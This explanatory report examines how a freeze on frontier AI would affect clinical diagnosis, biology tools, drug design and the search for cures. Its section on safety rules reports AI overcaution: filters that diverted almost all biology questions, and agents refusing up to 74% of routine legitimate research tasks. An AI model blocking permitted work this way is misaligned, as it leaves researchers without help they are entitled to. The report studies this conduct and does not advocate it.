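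*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda's size, that would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. The improvement depended on managers actively encouraging staff to use the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. In 2025, the global health organisation PATH began a randomised trial at Penda to measure the tool's effect on patients' health.

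A randomised trial of more than 2,000 patients in two Chinese hospitals tested a different use. Patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, who received its summary. The average consultation fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. The chatbot saved time by taking the patient's history, which is far easier than solving a rare case.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of 76 real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). They graded its diagnoses at three points, from a patient's arrival to admission. At arrival, when the least information was available, the model's diagnosis was right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a physician. But the model saw only text, and its answers did not affect anyone's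 care.

Microsoft is planning a study at the same hospital in which patients will receive normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'. Сизов reports that Google published a study in The Lancet in October 2026 in which its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, talked to patients during real visits while doctors supervised.

Other studies show that a model's diagnostic skill doesn't always help the people who use it. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Their median scores on written cases were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, so the physicians who had it made little use of its ability. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found an even wider gap when they gave descriptions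 of medical problems to 1,298 members of the public in Britain. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who described the problem to a model in their own words did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without a model. Users left out important details, and some did not follow correct suggestions.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on research by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, who found that models usually got the final diagnosis right but did worse at a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. Doctors need that list most at the beginning, when it determines which tests to order. This finding is consistent with the MAI-DxO results. Nori and colleagues saw o3 stick with its initial diagnosis when it worked alone, and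 they designed the orchestrator partly to make the model keep considering other diagnoses.

### General models against medical ones

If a language model trained specially for medicine were much better than a general one, hospitals could worry less about limits on general-purpose AI. Developers favoured special training for a few years, but general models have since scored higher than a medical one on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of a general model, answered 86.5% of the questions correctly. Later that year, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with ordinary GPT-4 and carefully designed instructions. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% without such instructions.

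In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made a stricter comparison by testing medical language models against the general models they were built from. They gave each model three worked examples before each question. The medical version was clearly better in 12% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38%. In the other half, the difference could have been due to chance.

Finished medical products have done no better. In December 2025 Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants made for doctors, on 1,000 medical questions and conversations. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all outperformed them. The medical assistants gave less complete answers and took less account of the patient's situation. A doctor may still prefer an assistant that links its answers to trusted references.

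Medical training can still help a lot when the starting model is small. MedGemma is a family of open-weight medical models that Google made from its general-purpose Gemma models. The version with 27 billion weights scored 87.7% on MedQA, against 74.9% for the Gemma 3 model it came from. It can run on a single AI chip inside a hospital, so patients' records never have to leave the building. But o1-preview, which had no special medical training, had scored 8 points higher than MedGemma eight months earlier.

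Fine-tuning loses its advantage when a better general model comes out, because it improves only one particular model. Suppose a general model scores 75 and medical training raises its score to 88. If the next general model scores 92, the company has to repeat the training on that model or fall behind customers who use it as it is. The newer model has often been trained on much of the same public medical literature and reasons better about all of it. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things the medical data does not cover, such as following unusual instructions.

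Data that general AI companies can't get, such as the brain-scan model Neuro-VL's archive of hospital examinations, gives a more lasting advantage. Microsoft is trying something similar with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* calls the planned model a "frontier AI model for healthcare", and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the partners expect it in 2027. A compute threshold could cover such a model despite its medical purpose.

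A freeze on new general-purpose models would make fine-tuning existing ones for medicine more valuable. A company could spend several years improving a medical model without the risk that a new general model would overtake it. This would make up for some of the lost progress, and it would favour hospitals and companies with good data over those that rely on buying the latest model.

### If hospitals lost the models they have

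On its broadest reading, S. 5493 would end hospitals' access to today's frontier models. The orchestrator, the reference search and the safety checks would then have no model to run on until the hospital found another.

As a rough estimate from the MAI-DxO results, if a hospital had to replace GPT-5 with a model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on hard cases would fall from 83% to about 69% and wrong diagnoses would almost double. The weaker system would still be right nearly twice as often as the general physicians. A hospital that lost language models altogether would have to rely on its doctors' unaided diagnoses.

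A hospital that has downloaded MedGemma's open weights could keep using them, and could run them under an orchestrator. The compute limits would affect MedGemma's successors differently depending on their size. Google trained the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 on about 14 trillion tokens and the 4-billion-weight version on about 4 trillion, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

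6 × 4 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training another general model like the larger one, but would allow training one like the smaller with approval. The American pause would affect neither, since both were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP.

Hospitals that use a model over the internet have less control, because AI companies regularly withdraw old versions, often with a few months' notice. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, identifies the model in the Boston emergency study as o1-preview. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service in July 2025, nine months before *Science* published the results, so doctors who read the study could no longer get the same system.

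Companies retire models partly because old versions occupy chips that newer ones could use. A freeze would mostly remove that reason, because there would be no newer versions. But a company that lost its investors might shut down its service completely. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a hospital would also need someone to run the model. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a developer that shuts down a model to license it to another company for medical use.

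### If hospitals lost only the successors

If governments had stopped AI progress just after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, MAI-DxO's best score would be 83% instead of almost 87% on hard cases, and 80% instead of about 85% on emergency cases. With GPT-5.5, eight months later, it made roughly a quarter fewer errors on both sets. Losing that improvement would matter, although further gains on this test have to get smaller as scores approach 100%.

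The larger loss could be in abilities that doctors use but the test does not measure, such as choosing treatments, examining patients, combining what patients say with scans, and noticing changes over months. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects future models to accurately predict how a patient's medical record will develop. Current models may not be able to do this even with a better orchestrator, and a freeze could prevent future models from doing so.

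Hospitals and developers could still improve the other layers. Without changing the model, Microsoft made MAI-DxO on a tight budget slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone, with tests and visits that cost 84% less. Nori and colleagues designed MAI-DxO to work with models from many suppliers so that hospitals would not have to keep up with each new release.

Clinical use also lags well behind the newest models. The improvement at Penda came from GPT-4o, which solved 49% of the hard cases on its own. By the time Penda and OpenAI published their study, o3 could solve 79%. American regulators first cleared a medical device with a language model in June 2026. The Science study of MAI-DxO mainly used a model that was 14 months old when the study appeared, and the planned hospital study had no announced start date.

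The cause of this gap determines whether it would protect patients from a freeze. If a new model always takes three years to reach ordinary clinics because regulators and researchers need that long to test it, a two-year freeze would not affect clinics for three years. Clinics would then go two years without a better model. Patients would lose as much as they would without the delay, but three years later.

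But if clinics are slow to adopt AI because they lack money, good software and trained staff, they already have several generations of models to catch up on, and two years without a new one would give them time to do so. The evidence so far mostly supports this explanation. Penda's results depended on encouragement from managers, and the physicians in Goh's study gained almost nothing from using a model that far outperformed them. But better models might remove some of these obstacles, for example by asking patients for the details that the volunteers in Bean's study left out.

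A short freeze would therefore do fairly little harm to patients in most clinics, provided existing models stayed available. The harm would grow each year as clinics caught up with those models. It would grow fastest where patients rely on AI because no doctor is available, since nobody there can correct the mistakes a better model would have avoided.

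## Do AI tools for biology and drug design need general-purpose models?

Many of the best-known AI tools in biology do not need general-purpose models. Developers built AlphaFold and similar programs without one, training them on protein or DNA data. They make other tools by retraining a general-purpose language model on biological data. Since 2025, researchers have also used frontier models as assistants that propose experiments and operate the specialised tools. A freeze on frontier models would affect these assistants most.

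### Models trained only on biological data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

The program first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines them up. If the 20th and 85th amino acids tend to change together, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. A neural network collects such clues in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines the table in 48 rounds. Some steps use the fact that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network places the atoms in space and gives each amino acid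 a confidence score from 0 to 100.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes measured in laboratories. In a 2020 contest, entrants predicted proteins' shapes from their sequences before anyone had published the measured shapes. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

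AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Its last stage uses diffusion, the method behind the weather model GenCast, to turn random atom positions into a plausible structure. Tested on 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of the measured position about 76% of the time. The figure for Vina, a conventional program, was 52%, even though Vina started from the protein's measured shape.

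ESM3, a model built by EvolutionaryScale, can design new proteins. The company trained it by hiding parts of the sequence, shape and function of billions of proteins and having it fill them in. To design a protein, a scientist supplies the essential part and ESM3 fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale tested this on fluorescent proteins, which biologists use to make parts of a cell glow. One of the dozens of designs in the first round glowed faintly. The researchers used it as the starting point for a second round, which produced a protein about as bright as natural ones. This protein shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

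Evo 2 reads DNA and predicts the next letter. Scientists can use the same ability to judge a mutation, by comparing how probable the model finds the gene with and without it:

score = log P(mutated gene) − log P(original gene)

If a mutation makes the sequence a hundred times less probable, the score is −2 (in base-10 logarithms), which suggests that evolution has tended to remove such changes. The developers tested these scores on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Other scientists had already made nearly 4,000 changes to the gene in human cells and recorded which ones broke it. Evo 2 separated harmful changes from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. Designing DNA is harder, and only 16 of the roughly 300 virus genomes that researchers designed with Evo models worked.

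| Model | Input | Prediction | Methods from language modelling | Methods from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | An amino acid sequence and its relatives | Positions of the atoms | Attention, the core of the transformer; practice at filling in hidden letters | Comparison of related species; triangle geometry |
| AlphaFold 3 | Sequences and small molecules | Positions of all the atoms together | Attention | Diffusion, from image generation; triangle geometry |
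| ESM3 | Part of a protein | The missing parts | The transformer; filling in hidden parts | Compression of 3D shapes into a code |
| Evo 2 | DNA | The next letter | Prediction of the next token | Convolutions, from signal and image processing |

A freeze on frontier models would remove none of these tools, and specialists have kept improving them. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared how well programs ranked successful protein designs above unsuccessful ones, using 3,532 designs that laboratories had already tested for their ability to attach to a target. Guessing would score roughly 0.1 and a perfect ranking 1. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, the newer ESMFold2-Fast 0.62, and a combination of three newer programs 0.66, and none of these programs is a general-purpose model.

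Restricting general-purpose AI would mainly deprive biologists of methods that chatbot developers have not invented yet. A limit on training compute could do more harm, because the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 already exceed the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

### Language models retrained on biology

C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale University, is a language model trained on cell data written as text. Laboratory instruments can measure how active each gene is in a single cell. The developers list the gene names from most to least active, forming a "cell sentence". According to *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B*, the training data covered more than 50 million human and mouse cells, along with scientific papers. The largest version has 27 billion weights. Like MedGemma, it started as one of Google's Gemma models, which had already been trained on text about many of the same genes.

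Google used C2S-Scale to look for a cancer drug. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells do too little antigen presentation, the display of protein fragments on the cell surface. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would increase this display only where a weak immune signal from interferon was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in patient samples with the signal and in isolated cells without it. It predicted that silmitasertib would strongly increase antigen presentation with the signal but have little or no effect without it.

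Researchers tested this on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. The two together raised it by about 50%, so it is fairly clear that the combination mattered. But people chose the question, designed the two simulations and picked the drug to test. Azizi and Perozzi describe one successful prediction and give no success rate for the others. The result comes from cells in a dish, so it does not show that the treatment would shrink a tumour.

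Under a freeze, Google and Yale could keep C2S-Scale and train it on data from new cells, but they could not rebuild it from a new, better general-purpose model. That might matter, because Azizi and Perozzi report that smaller versions could not detect the effect of the interferon signal. But DeepSeek-R1, which is also open, already has about 25 times as many weights as C2S-Scale, so developers could build much larger versions without any new frontier model.

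### Frontier models as research assistants

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, splits the work of a research group among several agents, each a copy of Gemini. A scientist types in a goal. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another looks for flaws in them. A ranking agent runs debates between pairs of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Another agent then rewrites the best ones, and the debates continue.

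In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) first asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 highest-ranked suggestions to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. One, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned, but Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

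The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and only KIRA6 had a marked effect. The table gives the concentration that cut cell survival or growth by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
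| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia, for comparison) | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells. But the other lines, HL-60 and MOLM-13, needed about 5 and 10 times the concentration that already harmed the comparison cells, so KIRA6 could help only some patients at best.

In a second experiment, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's hypotheses about liver scarring, and drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. In a third, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had found the answer but not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first: the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. But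 New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist already had part of the answer, because it had access to a paper the group had published two years earlier showing that this DNA takes tails from viruses.

It is also unclear how much Co-Scientist's elaborate structure adds to the model inside it. Experts ranked its answers to 11 research questions against those of three ordinary models, with 1 as best and 4 as worst. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than 2.5, the average across all four systems.

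Newer assistants handle more steps of the research process. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes Robin, an assistant from the nonprofit FutureHouse that also interprets experimental results and revises its hypotheses. Robin proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, and people carried out the experiments.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment in which its Claude models had to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. This is often the first step towards a drug. Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, chose 16 targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to the work. About a third of it covered the science, and the rest covered managing a budget, checking results and supervising other agents. Claude then worked for one or two days without human advice on the designs, choosing where each binder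 should attach, running the design programs and ranking the results.

Two outside companies made the proteins and measured them without knowing which model had designed each one. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 worked. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of those targets.

| Model and set-up | Computing available per target (H100-hours) | Designs that worked |
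|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 14 targets at once | about 890 | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 14 targets at once | about 890 | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 2,500 | 35.1% |

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 10 to 15% of designs typically work in protein design projects today. On one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition, and Claude's best design bound more tightly to the target than the competition's winner. But no human team received the same tools and budget, so the experiment cannot separate Claude's skill from the effects of good software, a detailed guide and plenty of computing.

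The differences between the rows help to estimate the effect of a freeze. Replacing Opus with the stronger Mythos model added 4 percentage points. Letting Mythos concentrate on one target, with nearly three times the computing power, added 8, although the set of targets was slightly different. The stronger model did not always do better, since Opus found binders for TNFα, an inflammation-driving protein targeted by the drug Humira, and Mythos did not.

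Specialised, open-source programs also generated and scored every candidate. If a law made Claude unavailable, a protein engineer could still run these programs, but it would take days or weeks. Many laboratories have no protein engineer, so losing the general-purpose model would delay a well-staffed laboratory, while a small one might have to abandon the project.

Adaptyv, one of the two testing companies, points out that binding is only the first step and that the proteins are not real therapeutics. The next steps include checking that a candidate is stable, works in living cells and is safe. A better general-purpose model might help more with those steps, because they require more judgement and fewer ready-made programs exist for them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives a reason to expect slower progress there. Tests in biology are slow, costly and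 only partly informative, whereas a computer can check thousands of attempts at a mathematical problem almost for free.

Other announcements from 2026 are harder to assess. The drug-design agent in *Latent-Y* (2026) was reportedly 56 times faster than experts, but the experts' times were estimated. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes agents that searched data from millions of brain cells and found leads that still need to be tested in experiments. Anthropic's announcement that its agents had discovered an unusual DNA pattern in viruses led to a dispute, which Hunt (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

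A freeze would leave today's assistants running, and developers could improve their results by letting them run longer. Co-Scientist's Elo ratings kept rising for as long as it ran, though the system assigns those ratings itself. But a freeze would stop the improvement that comes from better models. Gottweis and colleagues found that newer reasoning models produced competitive hypotheses with much less computing, and they expect Co-Scientist to improve with each new model.

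### Would a frontier budget go further on biology alone?

Some supporters of a narrow pause argue that it could speed up biology. They say a company that spent a frontier model's budget on biology alone would get a model far more capable in biology than today's general models.

Data is the first obstacle. Suppose the company has 10^27 FLOP. A rule of thumb for language models recommends about 20 tokens of training data per weight. Combined with the earlier formula for training compute, this gives:

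6 × weights × (20 × weights) = 10^27

The model would have about 2.9 trillion weights and need about 58 trillion tokens of training data. That is about 6 times the 9.3 trillion letters of DNA that Evo 2 trained on, and about 75 times the roughly 0.8 trillion different tokens in ESM3's data. Repeating the same data helps only up to a point. The ideal ratio of tokens to weights may differ for biology, but a larger budget does not create more data.

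More DNA data is available because sequencing is cheap, but much of it repeats what models have already been trained on. In 2025 Pascal Notin compared protein language models on laboratory measurements of what mutations do. Accuracy stopped rising between 1 and 4 billion weights, and smaller models that also used related sequences or known protein shapes did better. AlphaFold 3 also depends on its training data. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that its accuracy fell sharply on molecules and binding sites unlike those in its training set.

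The evidence on how much general training helps with biology is mixed. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports that C2S-Scale, which is built on the Gemma language model, did better than both specialised single-cell models and general-purpose language models. This suggests text and cell data work well together, but it does not show how C2S-Scale would have done without Gemma's general training.

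OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is closer to what supporters of a narrow pause have in mind, because OpenAI optimised it for biology and drug research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 kinds of research task and had no advantage on the other five. The largest gain was in planning how to copy pieces of DNA. A model trained on DNA alone would lack general skills such as reading papers, writing code and planning experiments.

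A company that moved its whole budget to biology would probably make real gains, but not in proportion to the money if it all went to training. The company might do better to spend much of the money on experiments. The two largest public collections of designed binders contain about 770 successful proteins, and Anthropic's experiment alone produced nearly another half of that number. A pause could help specialised models more than a larger training run would if it included funding for such experiments.

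### Safety rules that reach biology directly

A law aimed at superintelligence would affect biologists only indirectly, but many already face limits because their work resembles making a weapon. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that helps with such research could also help someone trying to poison people.

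In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger filters against biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI took similar steps for its ChatGPT agent in July. In 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, which led to a backlash from researchers (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*). An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

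Companies have begun to make exceptions for people they can identify. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to approved American organisations in April 2026 and opened it to approved organisations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict use to approved staff. Anthropic is setting up an access scheme with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the first participants have joined, while other biologists and chemists must use its Opus models.

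The filters already work like a partial freeze for those researchers, because better models exist that they cannot use in their research. In the binder experiment, Opus and Mythos differed by only 4 percentage points, but the gap may be wider for newer models or other tasks.

Two tests of how often filters block legitimate work seem to disagree. LatchBio, which sells data-analysis software to biologists, gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5's supplier blocked 40% of the tasks before they reached the model, while the model itself refused only 4%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that most of the 52 models tested answered nearly all of 144 harmless biology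 questions, and that even the strictest answered 75%.

SecureBio's test asked questions, while LatchBio's assigned laboratory analyses full of words such as "pathogen" that can trigger a filter. SecureBio also has a separate set of 149 questions that a model should answer only for verified researchers. It counts a refusal on these as a success, even though the refusal would hinder a virologist without verified access. Filters therefore seem to do little harm to students and most doctors, and much more to people who study infectious diseases. Neither test measured how much research the filters delayed.

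Some researchers want similar checks for specialised tools. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that universities and other institutions vouch for users of tools such as AlphaFold, ESM3 and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* would match the checks to each tool's risk, so that a program predicting which proteins interact would need far fewer than a model trained on dangerous pathogens. Such rules could affect AlphaFold's users even if general-purpose AI faced no limits. Commercial licence terms already restrict some of these tools and prevented Claude from using ESM3 or the AlphaFold 3 weights in the binder experiment.

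Checks on users work poorly once anyone can download a model. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, and it estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. A virologist whom Fable 5 blocks can use an open model instead, and so can someone planning an attack. A freeze on frontier models would stop both from getting stronger models and give companies time to refine their filters and verify more of the scientists they now block.

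## Would cures come later if general-purpose AI stopped advancing?

Some cures would probably come later if general-purpose AI stopped advancing, but nobody can yet say how much later. So far, AI has mainly sped up the search for drugs, but clinical trials take up most of the time before approval. More capable AI could make a bigger difference if it found treatments that work better, because most drugs that enter trials fail. The main dispute is whether AI could find such treatments without much better data about the human body.

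### The argument for faster cures

Daniel Castro, who heads ITIF, objected to the Sanders-Casar bill, arguing that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He did not estimate how much sooner medical breakthroughs would come without the bill.

Amodei makes a much fuller case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could direct laboratory robots or tell human scientists which experiments to run. Amodei predicts that in 5 to 10 years they would make the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

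The prediction rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries began as small projects, so money was not the main limit. Some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei doesn't predict more than a tenfold gain because some experiments have to be done in sequence, and cells and animals take time to grow.

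The history of CRISPR also shows that discovering something sooner doesn't necessarily make it quicker to develop. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and British regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If an AI had found the idea ten years earlier, the treatment might have arrived ten years earlier too. But developers would still have needed 11 years to get from the tool to an approved treatment, unless the AI had also found a way to speed up that work.

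Amodei thinks AI could help cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. The AI news site Transformer reported in August 2026 that cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, or about 9.8 million a year. If a 95% cut reached everyone, it would prevent about 9.3 million deaths a year, so each year of delay would mean that many more deaths. Even a 10% chance of causing a one-year delay would mean about 930,000 more deaths in expectation.

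### Why critics expect less

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she asks whether a lack of intelligence is what stands in the way of a cure. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her answer that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives are bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence.

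Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, argues in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026) that the slowness of biological experiments also limits the data on cancer. Doctors cannot experiment on people as freely as an AI learning chess can play games against itself.

The *AI vs Cancer* summary of Javorsky's essay adds that simulating one human body for a week would take as long as the age of the universe, even with computer chips covering the Earth. This rules out simulating the body from basic physics, but a useful AI might not need to do that. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds.

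AlphaFold could learn this shortcut because it had a large, clean archive of measured protein shapes, with a clear right answer for each protein. Transformer points out that no such archive exists for cancer, which is a name for more than 200 diseases. The cells in a single tumour carry different mutations and keep changing. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so scientists cannot follow one cell through these changes that way.

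Hospitals and laboratories have a lot of old data, but much of it is in poor condition. According to the summary of Javorsky's essay, American health records were built to maximise billing, one example of how incentives hold research back. Many laboratory results are in paper notebooks or on old disks, often without important details. Better AI could help organise these records but could not recover measurements that nobody made.

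Javorsky also argues from history, saying in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days by some estimates, while the number of approved therapies has stayed flat. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The growth of medical knowledge is a poor measure of the rare, important discoveries that Amodei has in mind. Approvals have not stayed flat either, since the FDA approved about twice as many new drugs a year from 2015 to 2024 as in the 2000s, though that rise is tiny compared with the growth in knowledge.

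None of these critics thinks AI is useless against cancer. Pierson is certain it will contribute to a cure, and argues that researchers have not yet taken full advantage of the AI they already have.

### Could better AI remove the obstacles?

Amodei accepts most of these obstacles, naming slow experiments, missing data, biological complexity and the rules for human trials as limits on what intelligence can do. But he predicts that AI would gradually find ways around them, for example by inventing better measuring instruments or growing laboratory tissue to replace some animal tests. In his view, critics wrongly treat AI as a tool for analysing existing data, when it could act as a biologist and decide what to measure next.

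Amodei also expects better drugs to need shorter trials. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs help only a little, so researchers need many patients to tell the benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups:

patients per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). A trial needs 1,600 patients per group when d = 0.1 and 64 when d = 0.5, so a drug that is five times as effective needs one twenty-fifth as many patients. Amodei's example of speed is the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

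Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that a better drug does not always produce trial results sooner. As Transformer explains, a trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to last at least five years. The COVID trials finished quickly partly because many people in the comparison groups caught the virus within months.

Researchers could avoid some of this waiting if they had a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicted survival. Teslo and Amodei both want better measures of this kind. AI might help find them, but researchers would have to check each one against the results of trials that run at today's speed. The new measures could therefore save a lot of time, but mostly for later drugs.

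Amodei and Teslo disagree about which rules to change. Amodei wants regulators to prepare for many unusually effective drugs and approve them faster, while Teslo wants more early trials in people and wants them done faster. Governments could make either change during a freeze on AI.

### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

No drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, according to Transformer. Some people on social media credited AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine that was in the news that month. Its developers did use machine learning, but they began testing it in people before ChatGPT existed.

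Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico used AI to find a protein involved in the scarring, called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that going from finding the protein to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (2026) gives 3 to 5 years as the usual time.

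New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Researchers check safety in a small group in phase 1, look for the first signs that the drug works in phase 2, and test it in many more patients in phase 3. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a small phase 2 trial at 22 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the trial's researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. Side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

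The main sign of benefit was an increase in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. BiopharmaTrend reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, a difference of about 119. A change of roughly 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average considerably, and the disease lasts for years. AJMC, a medical news outlet, notes that longer and larger trials must confirm the result.

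That confirmation has only just begun. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug made with generative AI, a category that excludes drugs designed with older computer methods.

Rentosertib's development supports the critics on timing. Insilico found the drug in 18 months, but human trials began in early 2022 and the largest is only now starting. Insilico designed the drug before ChatGPT came out, so it also shows what specialised AI can do without frontier models.

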